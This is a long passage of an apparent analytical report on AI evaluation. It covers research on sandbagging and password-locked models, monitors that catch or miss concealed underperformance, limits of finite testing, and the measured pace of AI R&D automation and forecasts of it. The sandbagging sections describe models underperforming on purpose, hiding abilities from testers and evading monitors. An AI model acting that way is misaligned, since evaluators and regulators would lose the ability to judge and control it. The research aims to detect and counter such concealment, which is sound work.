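Someone assessing danger should give more weight to the higher score, since a person who wants to misuse a model will choose the settings that work best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some AI agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

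### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model strategically underperforms on a test. No one was sandbagging in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, but a model might do it to avoid restrictions, or a developer might arrange it to get a dangerous product approved. To study how well testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need models with a hidden ability they already know about, so they train models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

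With the password, the researchers can measure what the model is able to do. They then try to get the same performance without it, and calculate how much of the gap they have closed:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, a model might score 70% with the password and 25% without it. If better prompting raises the second score to 61%, the testers have recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

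Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The Elicitation Game*. Their models, which included versions of the small open model Mistral-7B, had either hidden knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction or a hidden ability to solve programming problems. The team tested the knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new kind that was harder to overcome.

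On the multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the ability from both kinds of model. Testers showed the model several answered questions first, or wrote the beginning of its answer, and combining such techniques helped. Activation steering, which changes the signals inside a model while it runs, did not work. On the programming problems, only further training recovered the ability from the more resistant model. Training on correct solutions and training the model not to refuse requests both worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training wherever testers can do it.

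*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a later method that recovered much of the knowledge without further training. Like the earlier steering, it alters a model's internal signals, but more successfully. The table shows its results on password-locked models answering the multiple-choice questions.

| Locked model | Share of hidden ability recovered |
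|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained to follow instructions | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, base version | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% |

Altering the signals in a random direction recovered about 0%, so the success depended on the direction chosen. On programming, the method worked with specialist code models but was unreliable with a general reasoning model, whose writing also became less fluent. A tester who tried it only on the Mistral models would have overestimated how well it works on others.

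In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sandbagging inside four larger models. They gave each model the same 400 questions, both with instructions to answer correctly and with incentives to answer wrongly. They compared how strongly its attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) varied together in each case. Heads that normally varied together as a group did so less when the model sandbagged. On average, switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random ones. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly.

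But choosing those heads required recordings of the same model answering honestly, which testers who suspect an unfamiliar model of sandbagging may not know how to get. Niyigaba and colleagues also report that knowing which heads had changed improved existing elicitation methods, both those that alter only the prompt and those that alter the model itself.

### Removing concealment without detecting it

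Testers have a harder job when they don't know which models are sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. Two models underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages.

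The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious. The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

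Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Suppose 10 of 100 models are sandbagging, and all 10 improve after training, along with 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Then only a quarter of the 40 models that improve are sandbagging.

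Many safety decisions don't depend on knowing why a model scored lower before training. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon can use the score after training. That score might be misleading if the training taught the ability instead of revealing it, but training on one demonstration can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. It could teach the required format, and it would be useful to know if it had.

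The demonstrations had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training it on other tasks did not restore its performance, so testers would need an example of each dangerous task they were worried about. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't work either, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game*. The team also got its demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones it was testing. Testers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use, and if its abilities exceed those of human experts, there may be nobody who can write a correct demonstration.

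Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. Their sandbagging models all came from one base model, and their tests had clear right answers. A model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch because it could reveal the strategy in its written reasoning, or harder to catch if it adapts to the testers' methods.

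### What the evaluator can tell apart

A test can also miss an ability that the model does show, because the evaluator can't perceive it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a single-author preprint, builds a mathematical theory on the idea that nobody can grade a difference they can't perceive. It represents each agent, whether a person or an AI, by a partition, which groups together the inputs that look the same to that agent.

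A shortened version of Mahran's example has four inputs, each a worked solution with sound or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sees two groups, the 3s and the 8s. It sends the examinee each solution in turn and accepts any reply with the same final answer. Three examinees might reply as follows.

| Solution sent | Reads everything but hides it | Reads only the answer | Mistakes 8 for 3 |
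|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
| Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 (fails) |
| Flawed, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 (fails) |

The first two examinees pass with identical replies, although one can tell sound reasoning from flawed and the other can't. An examinee can always ignore detail that the evaluator doesn't see. The third examinee, however, can't tell 3 from 8, so it must give both the same reply, and the evaluator will reject that reply in at least one case.

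There are 15 ways to group four inputs. A pass rules out 11 of them, because the examinee must be able to tell the 3s from the 8s. The remaining four range from an examinee that reads only the answer to one that distinguishes all four solutions. A pass therefore gives only a lower bound on the distinctions the examinee can draw. A failure shows that a distinction is missing only if the examinee was doing its best. Otherwise, all 15 groupings remain possible.

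A second evaluator helps only if it can tell apart two inputs that look the same to the first. Here, another evaluator that reads only the final answer would add nothing, just as a second AI judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. One that reads only the reasoning would help a lot, because the two together could distinguish all four solutions. An examinee that passed their joint test would have shown that it could distinguish them too.

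But even the joint test can't identify the examinee that is hiding its ability. If that examinee keeps sending back sound reasoning, it now fails on the flawed solutions, but so does the examinee that really can't read the reasoning. A tester who had only the original evaluator and treated every failure as a sign of sandbagging would do even worse, accusing the honest examinee that mistakes 8 for 3 and clearing the one that was hiding its ability.

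Mahran also proves that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator can tell the two apart from their replies. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model can predict how the weaker one would behave on every input and can work out the matching reply. It shows that suitable replies exist, not that a real system would find them or tend to use them.

The guarantee that tests will expose a missing distinction depends on two assumptions. First, the tester must try both of the inputs that the examinee confuses. This is easy with four inputs, but a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word prompts. Second, the examinee must always give the same reply to the same input. An examinee that replies at random could pass on both confused inputs by luck, with a probability of at most 1/4. If the tester tries each input three times, the probability of passing every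 time falls to at most 1/64.

The larger difficulty is that a program can distinguish two inputs without doing anything useful with them. A program that returns every message unchanged would pass the test in the example, because it gives each input a different output, but it understands none of them. The theory does establish that some distinctions are necessary. For example, an examinee that can't tell 3 from 8 can't reliably check arithmetic. But language models can usually copy their prompts, so by this definition they already distinguish almost everything. Mahran acknowledges that their wrong answers then reflect a lack of competence, which the theory barely addresses.

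The theory is most useful for explaining why better elicitation can't make up for a judge who can't follow the work. Mahran predicts that extra effort with an examinee won't help testers detect concealment unless it breaks the concealment, but that a more perceptive evaluator might help. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

### When a limited number of tests is enough

An evaluator can't try every input, even if it grades every answer correctly. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a limited number of tests can support a claim about all inputs. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about every case.

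A model's average performance is comparatively easy to estimate. As in an opinion poll, about 400 randomly drawn questions are enough to estimate its success rate to within five percentage points. This works for any model, provided the test questions come from the same source as the questions it will face later.

If testers want reliable estimates for m different settings, such as hospitals, law firms and schools, a sufficient number of tests grows in proportion to:

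(1 + V) × log(m / δ) / ε²

Here ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance that some estimate is off by more than ε. V measures how poorly the best single pool of questions represents the setting it represents worst. If all the settings use the same mix of questions, V is 0. If ten settings have no questions in common, V is 9, and testers need at least ten times as many questions as they would if V were 0.

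A claim about every case is much harder to support. Suppose each input consists of 40 yes-or-no values, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. One model is always right, and another is wrong only on a single block of 1,001 neighbouring inputs. If nobody knows where the block is, even 275 million tests have at most about a 25% chance of hitting it. The second model fails only about once in a billion cases, so its average performance looks perfect. Wu and colleagues prove that no choice of tests avoids this problem in general, even for models that can be described in far fewer symbols than there are tests.

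Tests can reveal more if testers already know what kind of function a model computes. A parity function, for example, takes a list of yes-or-no values and reports whether a chosen set of them contains an odd or even number of yeses. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if testers know that a model computes a parity function, and it computes the wrong one, ten random tests have a 99.9% chance of revealing the error. But nobody knows of a comparable rule that would let testers infer how language models behave on untested prompts.

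A password-locked model is a practical example of the harder case, because it behaves differently on only a tiny share of possible prompts. Random testing would almost certainly miss the password. The resulting estimate would be accurate for how the model performs without the password, but a poor guide to what the model can do. Wu and colleagues define a capability by the responses a model gives, but safety evaluators also need to know what it could do under other conditions.

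### Claiming that an ability is absent

Before releasing a model, a developer may argue that it is safe because it can't do something dangerous, such as design a biological weapon. The evidence is usually that the model failed the relevant tests. But failing is weak evidence unless a model with the ability would have passed.

The premise can rest on cooperation. If the model did its best and the testers gave it suitable tools, its failure is evidence that it lacks the ability. Mahran argues that anyone who relies only on a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability must assume such cooperation. Asking the model whether it cooperated doesn't help much, because a model that hides an ability can also lie about having cooperated. The developer's cooperation matters too, because outside testers usually depend on the developer for access.

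Testers can also try to show that their methods would have uncovered the ability whether or not the model cooperated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several ways to make tests less likely to underestimate a model, including testing versions without the safeguards that make it refuse, giving it tools, and slightly modifying its internal workings. But it concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

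The more pessimistic reading of Mahran's theorem is probably too strong, because the theorem covers only a fixed model that imitates a weaker one perfectly. Real concealment has usually been imperfect. In *The Elicitation Game*, some prompts recovered knowledge because the models' imitation failed on those prompts. Even when every prompt fails, further training can work because it changes the model, so the theorem no longer applies. The proof by Wu and colleagues also assumes that testers can't retrain the model or look inside it.

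Other experiments support this reply. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' internal parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, but models told to underperform often improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. According to Mahran, the improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in that part of the study. Chloe Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI monitor read models' reasoning and answers. When the models didn't know about the monitor, it approved 2% to 6% of their successful attempts at sandbagging. When they knew about it and tried to hide what they were doing, it approved 16% to 36%, so it still caught most attempts.

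In nearly all these experiments, researchers had told or trained the models to underperform. Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large, which had instructions to do its best but found a note giving it a reason to underperform. Noise raised its accuracy too, from about 67% to 100% in two runs on a set of 30 mathematics problems. This is closer to the case that worries safety researchers, but the evidence comes from only one model and a small set of problems.

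Developers can measure how well their methods work by hiding known abilities in copies of their own model and asking testers to recover them. The number of copies matters. If the testers recover the ability in all n copies, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The main game that Taylor and colleagues ran used two copies. Methods that succeed on both could still miss up to 78% of similar cases. That figure falls to 26% with 10 successes out of 10 and 3% with 100 out of 100. Even a hundred successes would be little evidence that the methods work on an ability that a model had hidden in some other way.

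A developer can more confidently make the narrower claim that the model failed after a stated amount of training on expert demonstrations, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. A regulator can learn something from this about what a misuser with similar resources could achieve, even if the model has the ability. The claim does not cover someone with a larger budget, better demonstrations or a harness like the one that raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

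## AI research inside companies: what outsiders can infer about its pace

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, for tasks ranging from suggesting a line of code to running a whole experiment. Researchers call this AI R&D (research and development) automation. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design their own successors without human help. If automation makes progress much faster, regulators and safety researchers will have less time to prepare for each new model. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders have to infer the pace from what companies publish and which models they release.

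### What the companies report

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the constraint.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition, under which Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. On the same scale, Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work.

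The 26% figure can rise much faster than Claude's contribution. If "most" means more than half, and Claude goes from doing 45% of every task to doing 55%, the share of tasks it leads rises from 0% to 100%. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so a change in their ratings could also change the figure.

OpenAI's data look less dramatic than Anthropic's. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing no growth in the 80% time horizon on real research tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures, even if the two companies are much alike, because AI can take over more short tasks without getting better at long ones.

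Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report it published with the model, did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### Share of work, speed of research and speed of progress

These reports describe three different quantities: the share of research that AI does, how quickly projects get finished, and how quickly the resulting models improve. AI's share of the research can rise a lot while the rate at which models improve hardly changes.

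Suppose a research project takes ten days. Staff spend four days writing code and analysing data, the experiments run for four days on the company's chips, and colleagues spend two days reviewing the work. AI takes over the coding and analysis and does them 12 times as fast. This automates 40% of the project, but the project still takes 6.3 days, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. If the AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the project takes 8.3 days and research is only 1.2 times as fast. Progress may speed up by less than research does, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

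In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and in November it published its own estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times in the company's progress. The two numbers could both be right, because if AI made people 12 times as fast at about 52% of the work and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast. But people often overestimate how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

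By the same arithmetic, the last part of the work to be automated matters most. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could be at most 10 times as fast. The limit would be 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that AI could do most research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing the research direction, limited the overall pace. Measures of automation would then be high even though research had not sped up. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically but would barely change the measures.

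### A test from outside

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside companies. Benchmarks should still eventually show an acceleration, though they can't show its cause.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has been rising by about 15 points a year. If that pace doubled, the best score would be about 7.5 points above the old trend after six months.

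That is about as much as scores rise with one good release. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months earlier. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is also about that wide. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in, but this matters less, since o1's score differs by only 0.4 points between two editions of the index.

To see how long a test would take, suppose that new leading models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, because of measurement error and real differences in quality between releases. An observer who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm should then wait for a model about 4.9 points above the trend. The table shows how likely one release is to pass that mark.

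| Time since the pace changed | Pace 1.5 times as fast | Pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11% | 21% |
| 4 months | 21% | 51% |
| 6 months | 35% | 80% |
| 12 months | 80% | Over 99% |

An observer could therefore easily miss a doubling of the pace for several months, and a smaller acceleration for most of a year. Checking every release would reveal either one sooner but cause more false alarms. With ten releases and no acceleration, the chance that at least one sets off a false alarm is about 40%.

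The best public scores up to June 2026 closely fit the old trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a rate of 15 points a year predicts 160 for April 2026 and 162.5 for June. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. This is fairly good evidence that the best released models had not been improving at double the old pace since the previous autumn. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because a company that starts behind its rivals can double its pace without raising the best public score until it takes the lead.

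A rise above the trend would still not show that AI had caused it, because more computing power could have the same effect. Suppose that 5 of the usual 15 points a year come from training with more computing power and the other 10 from better methods. If a company opened a large new data centre and got two years' worth of growth in computing power in six months, it would gain 10 points from computing power instead of 2.5. Doubling the overall pace would add the same 7.5 points over those six months.

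Outsiders could miss a real acceleration if a company also began holding back its models for longer. After six months at double the old pace, the company's best internal model would be 15 points better than at the start. If the company now waited three months longer than before to release each model, the public would see a gain of only 7.5 points, the same as in six months at the old pace.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

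From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

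The estimate of 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from benchmark scores.

METR's figure for the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 times estimated in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October. TheZvi says that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

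METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI, instead of 1.9 times. That help would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than the near doubling in the overall pace.

This distinction could matter for Anthropic's safety policy. Its threshold for AI R&D automation, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. The baseline also matters. Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast before April 2024 as afterwards, so a company can double the 2018–2024 pace much more easily than the recent one.

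METR's result has other weaknesses. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR. It also says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but gets free use of AI companies' models, including for its research and engineering.

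### Fourteen metrics, mostly inside the company

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation, its effect on progress, and how well people oversee it. The table groups the metrics by who could collect them.

| Who could collect it | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, by testing released models | Performance on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed to reach a given score |
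| Outsiders, as rough estimates | Number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing power as a share of research spending |
| Mainly the company | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; defects in AI-written work; attempts by AI to subvert research; tests of whether monitoring would catch such attempts; lists of what AI may do without approval |

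The metrics that outsiders can estimate are also hard to interpret. For example, outsiders can partly track how many researchers a company employs through sites such as LinkedIn. A company that automates its research might need fewer researchers, but it might also hire more, because AI can make each one more valuable until automation is complete.

The share of research spending that goes to computing power is similarly ambiguous, because it can rise either when AI replaces staff or when the company trains a larger model. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so the share is 75%. If it replaces half of the $2 billion with AI systems that cost $1 billion to run, the share rises to 87.5%. The share also rises to 87.5% if the company replaces nobody but spends $8 billion more on a larger training run.

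A better sign is how much computing power a company uses to run its models internally compared with how much it uses to serve customers. If both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger. If internal use grows much faster, the company's researchers are probably relying more on AI. Outsiders can estimate a company's total spending on computing power, but not in enough detail to make this comparison well.

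Chan and colleagues also point out that most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened. They recommend combining metrics, because a single one can mislead. For example, AI taking part in more major decisions while defects in its work increase would be more worrying than either trend alone.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI R&D automation in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works. It describes four such models, and a finding like METR's is compatible with each of them.

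| Model of research | What happens as AI does more | How it could explain a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next | The compounding has begun |
| Fizzle | Improvements get harder faster than AI gets better | A temporary rise before a plateau |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do limit the whole | AI has taken over the easier tasks |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Research is faster, but people are still central |

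Toner and colleagues give two examples of evidence that people interpret differently depending on how fast they expect AI to progress. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that somebody would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the second group expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The first group replies that AI is taking over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so success with them is weak evidence about the others. If both groups consider an observation equally likely, it doesn't favour either view.

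However, people's views about the next year or two can be tested, even if those about the eventual outcome can't. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet, and METR's report counts against this, at least for Anthropic. According to TheZvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the CSET workshop, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Many people revised their forecasts in response to the report.

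What remains is a disagreement about feedback. Suppose that each unit of progress makes research faster by enough to produce k further units. One unit of progress from other sources then produces 1 + k + k² + … units in total. If k is below 1, this adds up to:

total progress = 1 / (1 − k)

Suppose each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce k further units. If k is 0.2, one initial unit leads to a total of 1.25 units. If k is 0.5, the total is 2 units, so progress settles at twice the pace it would have without feedback. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. A doubled pace alone therefore isn't evidence that progress will run away, and it matters more whether the pace keeps rising.

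Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this simplified model puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their argument that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

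Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. The comparison is strongest for short experiments with a clear score and weaker for deciding which experiments to run at the largest scale, since a company can run only a few of those.

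METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for this debate.

### Could a company accelerate in secret?

Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the outside world. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. The more a model speeds up research, the more a company gains by keeping it from competitors. A company that fears government intervention also has a reason to understate how much of its research it has automated.

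AI progress inside a company can speed up without outsiders clearly seeing it, as happened to a modest degree at Anthropic. Outsiders could not clearly tell from its released models that the pace of its progress had roughly doubled. The evidence became much stronger once METR included models that were still private.

But a larger or longer acceleration would be harder to hide. A company that progresses at twice the old pace can keep its released models on the old trend only by adding half a month to their delay for every month that passes. After two years, it would be selling models a year older than its best ones while competitors took its customers. It would also need many employees to keep quiet and would have to pay for the computing power without attracting attention.

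Companies also have reasons to advertise their progress. Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish the main result shortly before the company's planned stock market debut, when appearing to make rapid progress could attract investors. This incentive makes complete secrecy less likely, but it is also a reason to be careful with such claims when they come from the company itself.

A sudden acceleration is the hardest case. If a company's progress became ten times as fast, it would make more than a year's ordinary progress in six weeks, less time than METR's investigation took. Outsiders could not rely on public benchmarks or occasional audits to warn them in time.

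### What disclosure would change

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and Infobae says it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers can't check that evidence, so they have to rely more on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and make the risks worse. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

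His argument applies to research methods but not to all the information outsiders need for a test. A company could publish when each major model finished training, its score on a public index and the computing power used to train it, without explaining how it improved the model. Outsiders could then compare internal progress with the old trend and check whether more computing power explains any difference. Competitors would still learn something from the scores, so a company might prefer to give them to a government or auditor first.

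Toner and colleagues suggest a similar division, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. They warn that strict legal requirements could backfire if lawyers began to control information that companies now share informally. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, since employees may see alarming developments that break no law.

Disclosing the pace of research would not show whether people still understand it, because Claude can "lead" a task with the approval of someone who doesn't know how the result works. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test that understanding directly. Independent auditors inside a company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then question those people for up to about 90 minutes,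 much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

The staff could use AI to find and display their work during the meeting, but not to answer for them. At least one of them would have to understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. They would not have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally knows. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release, even for internal use, of any system that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

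If auditors choose work at random and a share f of it would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. But measuring how common failures are is much harder than finding one. One failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to almost 29%.

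These audits are still only a proposal, but Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are stretched, though they may also comment less on code that needs less correction. Comprehension audits would be better evidence if auditors also tested people on work from before the company relied on AI. Programmers have always used code they don't fully understand, so without that comparison, a high failure rate could not show that automation was to blame.

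## Forecasts built on indirect signs of capability

Forecasters often can't observe the best current AI models, so they estimate capability from signs such as time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue. They then project it forward to predict when AI will reach a given level. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, explains its assumptions in enough detail for readers to follow most of the steps.

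### From a sign to a date

The group's August 2026 update forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that developers advance AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed pause would not show that they were wrong.

The forecasters express capability as effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model with a fixed set of methods, so a better method counts as extra computing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they put the best models at 161 in August, rising by 15 points a year. They then make three separate estimates of how much higher an Automated Coder would score, one each from time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. Each forecaster combines the three estimates, giving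 the most weight to coding speed-up.

A simplified version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the forecasters assume that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) / (u now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast, that the gain doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain, which is the speed multiple minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the result changes when one of his estimates changes.

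| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Programmers are now 1.2 times as fast | May 2029 |
| Programmers are now 4 times as fast | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder makes them 32 times as fast | September 2028 |

The figure of 1.2 is the higher of two estimates from METR's second experiment with developers, which METR thinks understated the benefit. The figure of 4 is an average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Switching between these estimates moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by 20 months, although both describe programmers who are already at work.

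The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. Staff reported being 1.25 times as fast with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, so the gain had doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and then to 5 months because growth seemed slower to colleagues he respects. The two surveys are not strictly comparable because the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

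Kokotajlo argues that staff exaggeration would hardly affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had been increasing. That is correct if staff always overstate the gain by the same factor. But if the earlier figure of 1.25 was accurate and the later one should have been 2, the gain doubled every 3.5 months rather than every two.

Steady doubling also assumes that the hardest coding tasks don't delay the rest. For programmers to be 20 times as fast, AI would have to do at least 95% of their work. The group's full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, so its doublings speed up. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks the trend might slow down instead if models' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill.

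A forecast based on time horizons depends on how fast the horizon grows and how long it must become. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and reduced the required horizon from three years of human work to one. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount to mid-2030. METR's measurements support the shorter doubling time, but the required horizon is a matter of judgement, and reducing it brings the date forward by almost seven months. The forecasters concede that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

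Kokotajlo had chosen his numbers without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident when all three methods gave similar dates in August. But the methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the numbers for all of them and used the same estimate of how fast effective compute was growing. If that estimate is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

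### Revenue as a sign of capability

Customers pay for AI that is useful to them, so revenue might capture improvements that benchmarks miss. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Read in reverse, this gives:

change in ECI = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue / old revenue)

Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $47 billion in May. In August, Reuters cited a source who said the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

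| Period | Growth in run rate | Implied rise in ECI | Rise at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
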